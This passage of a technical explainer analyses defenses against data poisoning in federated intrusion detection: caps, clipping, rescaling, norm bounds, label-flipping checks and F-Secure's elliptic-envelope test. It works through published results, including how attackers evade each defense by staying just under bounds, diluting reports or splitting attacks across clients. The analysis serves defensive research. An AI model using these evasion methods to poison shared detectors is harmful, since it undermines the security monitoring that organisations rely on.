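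| Spliced data | Cut genuine recordings into 12 blocks and changed their order | Only 0.12–0.36% of rows broke a rule on average, which is below the threshold |

The first two manipulations keep individual readings plausible but break the relationships between them. Splicing preserves those relationships except where two blocks meet. Results were worse at WADI because the software found no reliable tank balances there. At a fourth site, with a boiler and steam turbine, it found only three weak rules, and every batch passed.

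The rules also miss many real attacks. An attack counts as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke a rule. Five rules covered 12 of the 35 attacks recorded at SWaT, and nine rules covered 20. At WADI, the rules covered 3 of 14. The researchers added the last four SWaT rules after the first five missed a ten-hour attack, so the improvement may partly reflect tuning to the known attacks.

### Poisoned data behind a normal update

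The same study tested whether an aggregator could find the poisoning from model updates alone. Of the seven ways of combining updates it compared, four accepted between 73% and 100% of the updates trained on poisoned data, though plain averaging and clipping accept every update by design. The median also gave almost no protection, and the detector's ability to find the targeted attacks fell by 4.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

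FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on the server's own clean data, did much better. It accepted only 8% to 11% of the poisoned updates and limited the loss to between 1.4 and 2.0 points. Checking updates can work if the server has trustworthy data to compare them with. Without such data, it may be unable to distinguish a poisoned update from an honest one that reflects unusual equipment.

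The physical test has the opposite weakness. It accepted every client that trained on honest data and then tampered with the update, for example by reversing its direction. An aggregator therefore needs to run both tests.

### What an attacker who knows the physics can do

Nijsse and colleagues also gave the attacker the full list of rules and tolerances. The attacker took a poisoned batch, left the pump and valve states alone, and changed the other readings just enough that fewer than 0.5% of rows broke a rule. At SWaT, 38 of 60 adjusted replay batches (63%) passed with nine rules, and 51 of 60 (85%) passed with five.

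Across five ways of combining updates, the adjustments removed about 55% of the damage from replayed attacks, measured as lost detection of the targeted attacks. Rejecting the batches that still failed raised the total to 78% (95% confidence interval: 57% to 97%). These averages include only the runs in which the original attack did measurable damage (11 of 20 for plain averaging).

A more careful attacker would probably do better than those in the experiment. When those attackers could not adjust a batch successfully, they submitted the original, which was rejected, instead of choosing different data. Nijsse and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches directly for the most damaging data that satisfy every rule.

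One adjusted batch included a flow of −62 cubic metres per hour. The physical rules constrained that meter too loosely to exclude the value, but a sign rule would have caught it if water could flow in only one direction there. The attacker could then add the same limit to the adjustment, but would have less freedom to preserve the poison.

An attacker can also avoid the physical test by submitting honest data for checking and training on something else. Nijsse and colleagues designed a way to prove that hidden data follow the rules, but it does not prove that the client trained on those data. They suggest auditing some rounds by repeating the training on data that the client reveals.

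## How far does a cap limit an attacker, and which honest clients does it shut out?

A report that Word started the command prompt 2,000,000 times in one day can pass every validity rule. The aggregator needs a bound to stop such a report or reduce its effect. Choosing the bound is hard because one high enough for the busiest honest client also lets an attacker submit large false counts.

### Rejecting, clipping and rescaling

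Suppose an aggregator caps each client at 1,000,000 launches a day. A server that compiles software reports 4,000,000, including 40,000 launches of one pair. The aggregator could reject the report, or clip it by dividing every count by four. It could also *rescale* all reports, large and small, to the same total, such as 100,000 launches.

| Treatment | Launches the server contributes | Launches of the pair it contributes |
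|---|---|---|
| No bound | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Clip to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Rescale to 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Rescaling also enlarges small reports. A laptop's report of 20,000 launches is far below the cap, but rescaling would multiply each of its counts by five.

An attacker who knows the cap can send a report just below it, so rejecting and clipping limit that attacker equally. The choice matters more for honest clients and faulty software. Clipping keeps part of a busy honest server's report, but it also keeps part of a report inflated by a bug.

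Clipping a table can also erase rare pairs if the aggregator then rounds counts down to whole numbers. In the example, clipping reduces the count for a pair that the server launched once to 0.25, which rounds down to 0. The aggregator should therefore keep the fractions, and check that counts are whole numbers before it clips them.

A limit can apply to a single count, to the total of a report or to the overall size of a model update. With a limit of 1,000 launches per pair, a table of 3,258 pairs can still contain over three million launches. If the only limit is 1,000,000 launches in total, an attacker can still put all of them in one row. An aggregator can use both limits together, since each rejects some tables that the other allows.

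### The most that an attacker's clients can add

Suppose the aggregator accepts at most B launches of a pair from each client, and the attacker controls k clients. Let H be the honest clients' total for that pair after any clipping. Each of the attacker's clients adds at least 0 and at most B, so

H ≤ pooled count ≤ H + kB

The sign rule already guarantees the lower limit, and the cap adds an upper limit. Both hold no matter what the attacker knows. A cap on a report's total gives the same upper limit for every pair, because no single count can exceed the total.

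The guarantee is weak for sparse features. If honest clients saw a pair twice and B is 1,000, one false report can raise the pooled count from 2 to 1,002. The easiest target in the earlier examples needed about 90 false launches, so a single client could hide it. The pair of very common programs needed about 216,000, which would take about 216 clients at this cap. A cap below 90 would stop a single client from hiding the easiest target, but it would distort many honest reports.

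### Wagner's analysis of false readings

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) examines which statistics remain meaningful when an attacker controls a few of the contributors. The contributors are small devices that send measurements, such as temperatures, to a base station. In one example, a building turns on its air conditioning when the average temperature across all rooms gets too high. An occupant who wants a cooler building can hold a cigarette lighter under one sensor.

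An attacker who controls one of n readings has to change it by n times the amount they want to shift the average. With 100 sensors, adding 300 degrees to one reading raises the average by 3 degrees. If nothing limits the readings, one sensor is enough to produce any average the attacker wants. Wagner found similar weaknesses in other common statistics.

| Statistic | What one false reading can do |
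|---|---|
| Sum or average | Move it up or down without limit |
| Minimum | Lower it without limit, but raise it no further than the lowest honest reading |
| Maximum | Raise it without limit, but lower it no further than the highest honest reading |
| Count of "yes" answers | Change it by at most 1 |
| Average of readings clipped to the range from l to u | Change it by at most (u − l) / n |

The count is safe only if the base station checks that every answer is 0 or 1. The count is then a sum of values clipped to that range.

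Clipping, which Wagner calls truncation, limits the effect of k false readings on an average to k(u − l)/n. To judge whether that is small, Wagner compares the typical error under the worst possible attack with the typical error without one. For a clipped average, the ratio is approximately

α ≈ 1 + k(u − l) / (σ√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual readings. A ratio of 1 means that the attack makes no difference.

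Suppose 100 sensors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Their average then has a typical error of 0.2 degrees without an attack.

| Accepted range | False readings | Largest possible shift | Error ratio α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 degrees | 1 | 0.4 degrees | 3 |
| 0 to 40 degrees | 5 | 2.0 degrees | 11 |
| 15 to 25 degrees | 1 | 0.1 degrees | 1.5 |
| 15 to 25 degrees | 5 | 0.5 degrees | 3.5 |

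The narrower range cuts the attacker's influence to a quarter. But if a heat wave raises the true average to 28 degrees, the base station clips almost every honest reading and calculates an average of about 25. Wagner considered this trade-off unavoidable with clipping and recommended statistics such as the median instead.

These calculations assume that all the sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, so many honest readings outweigh a few false ones. Sparse features have too few honest readings for that to work. Wagner warned that resilient statistics work poorly for such needle-in-a-haystack problems, and gave the example of a fire alarm that has to react to smoke at a single sensor.

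An aggregator could use Wagner's safe statistic by counting how many clients have seen a pair instead of how often they launched it. Then k clients could add at most k to the count, but the detector could no longer distinguish a pair that ran once on each of ten machines from one that ran thousands of times on each. Five false reports would still more than triple the count for a pair seen by two honest clients.

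### A cap for F-Secure's fleet

The average client in F-Secure's attack study reported 91,007 launches, while the busiest reported 5,610,402, or about 62 times as many. If the aggregator capped each report at ten times the average, the limit would be 910,070 launches. Rejecting the busiest client's report would discard 25% of all launches in the pool, while clipping it to the cap would remove 4,700,332 launches, or 21%. Up to 18 other clients could also exceed the cap, though the published average and maximum don't show whether any did.

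Despite these losses, the cap would admit both of the study's attacks that added unrelated rare pairs. The larger one injected 345,466 launches, 38% of the cap.

Any cap that removes honest launches also helps this attack, because an attacker needs fewer false launches to move the thresholds when the pool is smaller. Rejecting the busiest client, for example, would cut the number needed to reach category 10 in the attack study's numbering from 227,000 to about 170,000.

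A cap at the average of 91,007 launches would stop the larger attack in its original form, but not the smaller one, which adds 9,047 false launches. Clients other than the busiest averaged about 68,600 launches, so a typical one could add the false launches and stay below the cap. An attacker with a busier client could leave out some of its real launches to make room. Clipping the busiest client alone would remove almost 25% of the pool, and every other client above the average would lose launches too.

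The cap would have to be much lower to rule out these attacks. The roughly 22,500 false launches needed for category 20 are a quarter of the average report, and the 2,250 needed for category 30 are 2.5% of it.

Separate caps for servers and laptops would reduce the damage to honest clients, but an attacker who controls a server would get the server's higher cap.

### Rescaling every report to the same total

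Kirichenko and colleagues recommended rescaling, for instance by having clients submit frequencies instead of counts. The values in each report then add up to 1, so every client has equal weight. With n clients, k attackers control at most k/n of the pool. In the attack study's pool of 247 clients, one attacker could control 0.4%, equivalent to 91,007 launches in the original pool.

Giving every client equal weight can help an attacker who controls a small client. Let A be the average number of launches per client and M the total in one client's report, including false launches. Rescaling multiplies the weight of each launch in that report by A/M. A report with 10,000 launches ends up with about nine times its original weight, while the busiest client's report keeps less than 2% of its weight.

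In the earlier postgres.exe example, 13,683 false launches raised the client's total to 107,106, so rescaling would reduce their weight by only 15%. A client with 5,000 real launches could reach the original weight with about 900 false launches.

Marchal and colleagues tested rescaling combined with 10% trimming against one attacker among 3,149 clients. With this trimming, the aggregator discards the largest 10% of the positive counts for each pair. It could not remove the attacker's counts for the target pairs because at most five honest clients had reported each pair. Four of the five target pairs still reached category 1. The fifth reached category 3, compared with category 2 with no defence.

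Rescaling made no difference to the attack that adds unrelated rare pairs. All five targets ended up in the same categories as they did without a defence.

Marchal and colleagues also concluded that rescaling reduces the number of false launches an attacker needs, and Patel repeated this in the blog summary. Their results support this conclusion for only some pairs. The table below gives each pair's pooled count after the attack, with the category it reached in brackets. Almost all of each count comes from the attacker.

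| Target pair | No defence | 10% trimming | 10% trimming and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 2,684,834 (1) | 216,198 (1) | 39,699 (1) |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 15,216 (1) | 11,256 (1) | 43,192 (1) |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 86,354 (2) | 18,602 (2) | 8,948 (3) |
| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 13,916 (1) | 9,006 (1) | 14,524 (1) |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 34,678 (1) | 6,893 (1) | 7,460 (1) |

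Compared with no defence, the count fell for three pairs and rose for two, almost tripling for services.exe. The decrease for KAPS.exe is hard to interpret because the attack achieved less than before.

Trimming alone lowered all five counts, so it explains part of the decrease. It probably did so by removing large honest counts of common pairs, which reduces the number of launches expected by chance. Adding rescaling raised the count for three pairs and lowered it for two. The comparison also depends on how the researchers converted shares of a report back into launches.

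Their more cautious statement, that rescaling can make attacks easier, is correct, but rescaling can also make them harder. If small clients often run the target's parent or child, giving those clients more weight makes the two programs look more common, so the attacker needs more false launches.

Rescaling with trimming also changed the model when there was no attack. Marchal and colleagues found that pairs that either the original or the changed model placed in category 1 or 2 moved by 0.75 categories on average, and by up to four. After rescaling, a client that runs 500 programs a day has as much influence as one that runs 5,000,000, so the model no longer describes how often programs start each other across the fleet.

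### Norm bounds on model updates

To calculate the norm of a model update, the aggregator squares the change in each weight, adds the squares and takes the square root. An update that changes two weights by 3 and −4 has a norm of 5. Clipping it to a norm of 1 gives 0.6 and −0.8, so the update becomes smaller but keeps its direction.

A cap on update norms gives a guarantee like the one for counts. If every accepted update has a norm of at most B, the combined contribution of k attackers has a norm of at most kB. If the aggregator averages m accepted updates, the attackers can move the average by at most kB/m. Rejecting honest updates reduces m and gives the attackers more influence.

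In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for intrusion detection at oilfields. They took a public dataset of industrial network traffic with normal activity and 14 types of attack, and divided it among ten simulated sites, each with a different mix of traffic. The servers also held 1,500 clean examples and trained a reference update on them in every round.

The system accepts a site's update if its norm is at most a chosen multiple of the reference norm and its direction is not too far from the reference's. The researchers trained a detector for 30 rounds with each bound and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every type of traffic equal weight.

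In the sign-flip attack, two of the ten sites reversed their updates and made them four times as large. This reduced the score to 0.091 when the aggregator simply averaged all the updates.

| Norm bound (multiple of the reference) | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from the most typical third of sites | Accepted from the least typical third | Score without an attack | Score under the sign-flip attack |
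|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 | 0.696 |

Tightening the bound from 3.5 to 1.5 shut out many honest sites without improving protection against this attack. It most often shut out the least typical sites, whose mix of traffic differed most from the clean examples. These can be the most valuable sites to a federation, because they have seen attacks that others have not. For example, one site training alone detected 73% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two parties, while federated training raised this to 100%. Still, the overall score without an attack fell by only 0.02 at the tightest bound, perhaps because even the least typical sites had about a third of their updates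 accepted.

Rejecting honest updates also weakened the tight bound's limit on the attackers. With two attackers among ten sites and every update accepted, a bound of 1.5 lets the attackers move the average by at most 0.3 times the reference norm. If the aggregator rejects 43.5% of the eight honest sites' updates, that limit rises to about 0.46, because the attackers then make up more of the average. With a bound of 3.5 and no rejections, the limit is 0.7.

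The bound of 5.0 probably worked because of the direction test. During early training, a typical honest update had a norm of 1.22 times the reference. A reversed update four times as large would have a norm of about 4.9 times the reference and could pass the bound. In a separate test with a bound of 3.5 and no direction test, the score under the attack was 0.691, so that bound was effective by itself.

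A bound chosen from early data can reject honest updates later in training. Aljumaily and colleagues measured honest updates during the first six rounds of one run, and the largest had a norm of 2.07 times the reference. A bound of 2.5 still rejected 9.2% of honest updates over the full 30 rounds, and the direction test can explain only about one percentage point of that. The reference norm shrinks as training converges, and honest updates apparently shrank less. Aljumaily and colleagues chose a bound of 3.5, which left enough room for honest updates.

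### An attacker just inside the norm bound

The same study tested attackers who knew the bound and sent updates at 95% of it, in a direction that made the detector worse. With a norm bound of 3.5 and no direction test, the score fell to 0.398 when two of the ten sites attacked and to 0.039 when three did. Plain averaging scored about the same against updates of the same size, at 0.393 and 0.046. The norm bound would still help against larger updates, which plain averaging would accept.

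A rough calculation explains the collapse. Each attacker's update has a norm of about 3.3 times the reference, compared with 1.22 times for a typical honest update. If the honest updates all point the same way and the attackers' updates point the opposite way, eight honest sites contribute 9.8 and two attackers subtract 6.7. With three attackers, seven honest sites contribute 8.5 and the attackers subtract 10, so the model moves backwards.

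Adding the direction test raised the scores to 0.645 and 0.571. When the researchers also clipped every accepted update to the reference norm, the score with three attackers rose to 0.641. In the rough calculation, an attacker's update now counts no more than a typical honest one, so seven honest sites outweigh three attackers.

With no attack, clipping lowered the score from 0.708 to 0.697. Rejecting every update above 1.5 times the reference lowered it more, to 0.688, although that limit was looser. Clipping can use a tight limit because an honest site with a large update still has some influence.

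Neither method stopped a small backdoor. Two sites added an artificial marker to half of their attack examples and labeled them as normal traffic, so that the detector would ignore attacks with it. The resulting updates were small and pointed in roughly the same direction as the reference. The detector classified essentially all marked attacks as normal, and clipping reduced that share only to 99.3%.

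The attackers also tripled the size of their backdoor updates, which succeeded 87% of the time without clipping and 5% with it. Clipping removes any advantage from the enlargement, but that doesn't explain why the enlarged updates did worse than the ordinary ones. The norm bound probably rejected many of the enlarged updates, and clipping then limited the effect of those that passed.

### Why flipped labels can pass a norm bound

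In a label-flipping attack, a client changes the labels of some of its training examples, such as marking recorded attacks as normal traffic, and then trains as usual. The attacker doesn't have to edit the update or make it larger. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) points out that clipping limits unusually large updates, but label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size.

This is because a classifier calculates a probability for every class for each example, and training moves those probabilities towards the label. Suppose a detector gives some traffic a 50% chance of being normal and a 50% chance of being an attack. If the label is "normal", training pushes the output for "normal" up by an amount proportional to 0.5 and the output for "attack" down by the same amount. If an attacker flips the label, both pushes reverse direction but stay the same size.

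Flipped labels cause larger corrections once the detector is more confident, because each correction is proportional to the difference between the label and the predicted probability. If the detector gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, that difference is 0.1 with the correct label and 0.9 with the flipped one. But the difference can never exceed 1, and the norm bound already has to leave room for honest sites with unusual traffic. An attacker can also flip fewer labels to make the update smaller.

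The oilfield results fit this explanation. In one test, Aljumaily and colleagues had two of the ten sites replace every label with the next one in the list of 15 classes. In another, the two sites relabeled all attacks as normal.

| Defence | Score without an attack | Labels shifted by one class | Attacks relabeled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Norm bound of 3.5 | 0.706 | 0.677 | 0.689 |
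| Norm bound of 3.5 and direction test | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.696 |

The norm bound made almost no difference, while the system with both tests rejected 90% of the updates from shifted labels and 87% of those from relabeled attacks. The flipped labels had changed the direction of the updates much more noticeably than their size. However, these attacks did little damage even without a defence, so the experiment is better evidence about detecting label flipping than about preventing serious harm.

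Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, found that these attacks had slight to severe effects on federated intrusion detection, depending on the dataset and training settings. They also found that protection is difficult when clients have different kinds of traffic.

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, flipped 60% of the labels at one of three clients. That client's detection accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the pooled model's accuracy remained stable. Their aggregator collects decision trees from all clients instead of averaging weights, so the two honest clients' trees may have outvoted the poisoned ones. The result therefore doesn't show that averaged updates would be equally safe.

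AntiFLipper replaces the size limit with an accuracy check that accounts for each client's mix of data. Each client reports how many examples of each class it has and how many the pooled model classifies correctly. A client with flipped labels will usually report low accuracy, but so will an honest client whose data are mostly of a difficult class. The server therefore compares each client's accuracy with the accuracy it would expect for that client's mix. If the model is right on 95% of normal traffic and 50% of a rare attack, a client with equal amounts of both should report about 72.5%.

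Rahman and colleagues tested this on images rather than network traffic. With 20 honest clients whose data differed widely, a server using the raw accuracy figures wrongly excluded 18.3 on average. Adjusting for each client's mix of data reduced this to zero. In another test, with less varied data, 8 of the 20 clients flipped all their labels. AntiFLipper, which also checks the direction of updates, found all eight and excluded no honest clients. Detection was less reliable when clients had very different data and the attackers also falsified their accuracy figures.

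## Can a test of the whole report catch records that pass every cap?

Attacks that add unrelated rare pairs can pass any cap loose enough to admit a busy server, but honest clients hardly ever launch so many rare pairs. Marchal and colleagues therefore designed a test of the whole report that measures how much of a client's activity is rare. This section uses their category numbers, from 1 (least suspicious) to 10 (most suspicious).

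### Eighteen numbers for each report

The sign rule already stops the attack with negative counts. The other two attacks both add launches that the pooled model considers rare, so the aggregator looks up the category of every pair in a report. For each category from 2 to 10, it then calculates two features:

- the *sum share*, which is the number of launches in that category divided by all launches in the report
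- the *max share*, which is the number of launches of the most frequent pair in that category divided by all launches in the report

Suppose a client reports 50,000 launches, of which 20 fall in category 6. If 12 of those belong to one pair, the sum share for category 6 is 0.04% and the max share is 0.024%. Nine categories give 18 features. The test leaves out category 1 because it contains only common launches.

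Honest values are tiny because of how the model defines its categories. Category 6 runs from the lowest 0.0001% of launches to the lowest 0.001%, so it holds about one launch in 110,000 across the pool. An attacker usually has to add far more than that.

Marchal and colleagues made a poisoned copy of each of 500 honest reports to see which features each attack changes. The target pair was in category 6.

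| Attack | False launches | Features that changed | Honest reports | Poisoned reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate the pair's count | 1,630 | Max share of category 6 | About 0.001% | 1–10% |
| Add unrelated rare pairs | 60,862 | Sum shares of categories 6, 7 and 8 | 0.00001–0.001% | 1–50% |

Inflating one pair mainly affects the max share, although it also raises the sum share of the same category. The unrelated pairs all score lower than the target, so each falls in the target's category or a more suspicious one.

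### How the elliptic envelope decides

F-Secure had many honest reports but no real poisoned ones, so the researchers trained a detector on honest reports alone. The detector, an *elliptic envelope*, fits the 18-dimensional equivalent of an ellipse around the honest reports, and the aggregator rejects any report outside it.

Let x be the list of a report's 18 features and μ the list of their typical values. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The report's distance d from the centre, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is given by

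d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If two features usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, a report two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A report two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of about 8.9, because that combination is much rarer. The envelope can therefore reject a report even when each feature would pass on its own.

A setting called *contamination* sets the size of the ellipse. In scikit-learn's *EllipticEnvelope*, a standard implementation, it is the share of the training data that falls outside the boundary, according to the documentation. A contamination of 0.05 excludes the most distant 5% of training reports, and 0.001 excludes 0.1%. The setting therefore roughly fixes the false rejection rate, as long as new honest reports resemble the old ones. Of 18,736 reports that F-Secure assumed to be honest, the envelope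 rejected 6.1% at a contamination of 0.05 and 0.1% at 0.001.

The method assumes that the features follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for shares that can't be negative and are mostly close to zero. The rejection rate is still about right because the software sets the boundary from the training reports.

A smaller ellipse rejects more honest reports, while a larger one leaves more room for poison. Marchal and colleagues measured this trade-off by training the envelope on 5,174 reports from one day and testing it on 500 honest reports from three days later. They also made nine poisoned versions of each honest test report.

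| Contamination | Poisoned reports caught (of 4,500) | Honest reports rejected (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,500 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 4,500 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 4,477 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 4,403 | 1 |

They also tried two other detectors that learn from normal examples alone. The isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a report from the rest, was too sensitive to its settings. With 100 trees, lowering its contamination setting from 0.01 to 0.005 cut detection from 100% to 82.5%. The one-class support vector machine did slightly better than the envelope, but the researchers preferred the simpler method.

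### AUROR, which sorts clients into two groups

The researchers compared the envelope with *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016). AUROR compares the reports of one round with each other, so it needs no training set of honest reports. For each feature, it divides the clients into two groups with similar values. If the centres of the two groups are far enough apart, AUROR treats the feature as a possible sign of poisoning and the smaller group as suspicious. It then excludes clients that fall in suspicious groups too often.

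Suspecting the smaller group is reasonable only if most clients are honest. AUROR also needs a minimum share of attackers, because a few poisoned reports may not form a group of their own. That minimum depends on the data. Shen and colleagues tested AUROR on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. It found every attacker when 10% to 30% of the clients were malicious, and the pooled model lost at most three percentage points of accuracy.

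F-Secure's version of AUROR used the same 18 features as the envelope and excluded any client that landed in the smaller group for at least four of them. It skipped the check on the distance between the groups' centres and treated all 18 features as informative. This probably put AUROR at a disadvantage, because splitting clients into two groups always produces two, even if every client is honest, and the distance check is meant to filter out meaningless splits.

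### Detection of full and divided attacks

In the main experiment, Marchal and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 reports in the pool, each with a complete attack like one a single client would submit. They repeated this for both attacks and the five target pairs from their earlier tests. The table shows how many of the 1,000 poisoned reports each method caught.

| Target pair | Inflated count: AUROR | Inflated count: envelope | Unrelated pairs: AUROR | Unrelated pairs: envelope |
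|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 664 | 1,000 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 875 | 1,000 | 956 | 1,000 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 943 | 1,000 | 963 | 1,000 |
| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 876 | 1,000 | 962 | 1,000 |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 917 | 1,000 | 931 | 1,000 |

The envelope checks each report separately, so its detection rate doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned, whereas AUROR's does. Almost a third of the pool was poisoned, which is close to the conditions in AUROR's original tests, but AUROR still missed up to a third of the poisoned reports. A complete attack needs only one accepted report to succeed, so an attacker could look for a client whose ordinary table would make the additions hard to detect.

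The researchers then split the inflation attack among 5, 10, 20 or 50 clients, so each had to add only a fraction of the false launches. The table shows the totals for the five target pairs.

| Clients sharing each attack | Poisoned reports in total | AUROR caught | Envelope caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 50 | 250 | 114 | 249 |

Splitting the attack across 50 clients made little difference to the envelope because each client's false launches still stood out. One of the smallest attacks, on Teams starting Outlook, needed about 14,500 false launches, or 290 from each client. Those 290 make up about 0.3% of a report of 90,000 launches, more than 300 times the pool-wide average for category 6.

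The one report that passed contained about 56,000 false launches of cabarc.exe from the command prompt and was part of the most demanding attack. Patel points out that it could supply only 2% of the launches the attack needed. But honest clients had reported that pair of programs just 24 times, so this one report would raise the pair's count more than 2,000-fold. The pair would stay far from category 1 but could become less suspicious.

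AUROR did badly here because 50 attackers are only 1.6% of the pool, far below the 10% at which Shen and colleagues tested it. It also flagged more than 500 honest reports. With so few poisoned reports to separate, the smaller group was mostly unusual honest clients.

### What the tests do to a pool without an attack

To measure side effects, Marchal and colleagues ran both methods on the 3,149 reports before poisoning any of them. The envelope rejected 241 reports (7.7%) and AUROR rejected 568 (18%). Compared with the original pooled model, the average pair moved by 0.14 categories with the envelope, 0.26 with AUROR, and 0.75 with rescaling combined with trimming. Most pairs stayed in the same category with both the envelope and AUROR, and only one pair moved by as many as three categories with the envelope.

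The comparison covered only pairs that at least one of the two models placed in category 1 or 2. It therefore excluded any rare pair that moved from category 6 to category 4, although such pairs matter most for detecting attacks.

The study also gives AUROR's false rejection rate as 0.3%, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. For the set of 18,736 reports behind that figure, 0.3% would mean about 56 rejections in a week, but AUROR flagged 568 reports on a single day of that week. The experiment with 1,000 poisoned reports also implies that AUROR rejected 18% to 19% of the honest ones. The researchers might have got 0.3% by grouping the whole week's reports at once, because a few extreme reports can then form the smaller group by themselves. Otherwise, the 0.3% is probably a mistake, and 18% is the better estimate for a daily pool.

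### How often a rejected report is really poisoned

*Precision* is the share of rejected reports that are poisoned. Marchal and colleagues report that the envelope's precision is about 85% against inflated counts and over 99% against unrelated pairs. Those figures apply only to a pool in which almost a third of the reports are poisoned, whereas a real attacker may control just one client.

If one report among 3,149 is poisoned, a false rejection rate of 6.1% means that the envelope rejects about 192 honest reports. Even if it also catches the poisoned one, only about one rejection in 193 is correct. The following table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attackers, assuming that the envelope catches every poisoned report.

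| Poisoned reports among 3,149 | Precision at contamination 0.05 | Precision at contamination 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 21% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 24% |

Even at the stricter setting of 0.001, the test would reject about 40 honest reports in a pool of 40,000. If it also caught the pool's single poisoned report, its precision would be 2.4%.

The harm from rejecting honest reports depends on what the aggregator does next. If it only leaves them out of that day's pool, losing 40 honest reports in 40,000 has little effect. If it bans or investigates the client after each rejection, that client will nearly always be innocent. Marchal and colleagues recommend considering a managed monitoring service, where people review the results, if an automated test is not precise enough.

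### Three months of daily use

F-Secure ran the envelope from July 5 to October 5, 2020, on an experimental version of the system that received over 40,000 reports a day. The researchers had trained the envelope in June on more than 250,000 reports, with a contamination of 0.001, and didn't retrain it during the trial.

The envelope rejected 20 to 80 reports a day, about 40 on average. They contained 0.02% to 0.15% of each day's launches, so they were somewhat smaller than the average report. The rejection rate fluctuated more from mid-July to early August, probably because of holidays, but showed no upward trend. A test that rarely needs retraining takes less work to run and gives attackers fewer chances to poison its training data.

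Most of the clients with rejected reports had only one rejected in the three months. A few dozen had between 10 and 45 rejected, and the researchers looked into 20 of these clients.

| What the client was doing | Clients |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Running rare but harmless software that launches many programs | 4 |
| Had just installed the monitoring software | 3 |
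| Installing software, updating it or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Undergoing a penetration test (an authorised attack) | 2 |
| Unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| Malfunctioning and launching the same program over and over | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |

None of the 20 was trying to poison the pool, but rejecting some of them probably improved the model. The two machines under test and the one used for malware analysis were reporting real attack behaviour, which the pooled model would otherwise have learned as normal. The envelope can therefore also catch honest clients that would poison the pool by accident.

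The fifteen clients in the first four rows were doing legitimate work. Servers are a quarter of the sample, so one kind of machine can have a much higher rejection rate even when the overall rate is 0.1%.

### The setting that F-Secure deployed

F-Secure knew of no poisoning during the three-month trial, so the trial measured false rejections but not detection. Most of the evidence that the envelope catches inflated counts, including all the results for divided attacks, was obtained with contamination set to 0.05. At that setting, the deployed system would have rejected about 2,400 honest reports a day instead of 40.

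The evidence for 0.001 is weaker. At that setting, the envelope caught all 5,000 reports with unrelated rare pairs, but in the preliminary experiment it missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned reports, or 0.5%. The missed reports were probably inflation attacks, since the other kind of attack caused no misses in the larger experiment. Marchal and colleagues criticize AUROR on the grounds that any detection rate below 100% lets an attacker choose a client that will pass, and the same argument applies to the envelope at 0.001.

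The preliminary experiment suggests 0.01 as a compromise. At that setting, the envelope missed nothing and rejected 3 of 500 honest reports (0.6%). At 40,000 reports a day, that would mean about 240 false rejections daily, though three rejections are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

### Attackers who know the features

The researchers designed their attacks before the test and didn't adapt them to it. An attacker who knows the 18 features can calculate them for a planned report, because the pooled model that defines the categories goes to every client. The envelope's exact boundary stays on the server, but an attacker could estimate normal values from the honest reports of machines they control.

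All 18 features are shares, so an attacker could try to dilute the false launches. The attack on Teams starting Outlook from a single client needs about 13,900 false launches, which make up 13% of the report in a table with 90,000 real ones. Padding the table with harmless category 1 launches up to a cap of 1,000,000 would reduce the share to 1.4%. That is still about 1,500 times the average for category 6, so the envelope would very likely reject it. Without a cap, the attacker could keep padding, though getting down to the average would take about 1.5 billion launches. By limiting dilution, the cap therefore helps the envelope catch false launches that fit under the cap.

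The combination is weaker when an attacker needs few false launches. The easiest pair in the earlier examples needed about 90, which would be 0.009% of a padded report. That is ten times the average for category 6, but some honest reports probably exceed it.

Attacks that cause false alarms may escape the test. The earlier attack on Word's document converter, for example, needed only extra launches of Word starting some other program. If the attacker chooses a common pair from category 1, the false launches don't raise any of the sum or max shares. They only increase the total, which makes the report appear to contain less rare activity. The aggregator could catch some of these attacks by adding a max share for category 1, although some honest servers also launch one common pair very often.

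### Scoring a model update on held-out data

A federated model's weights have no categories to count, so the server needs another way to summarise an update. It can run the client's model on data that it has kept aside and see how well the model performs. Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, tried this for federated intrusion detection. In each round, their server takes four steps:

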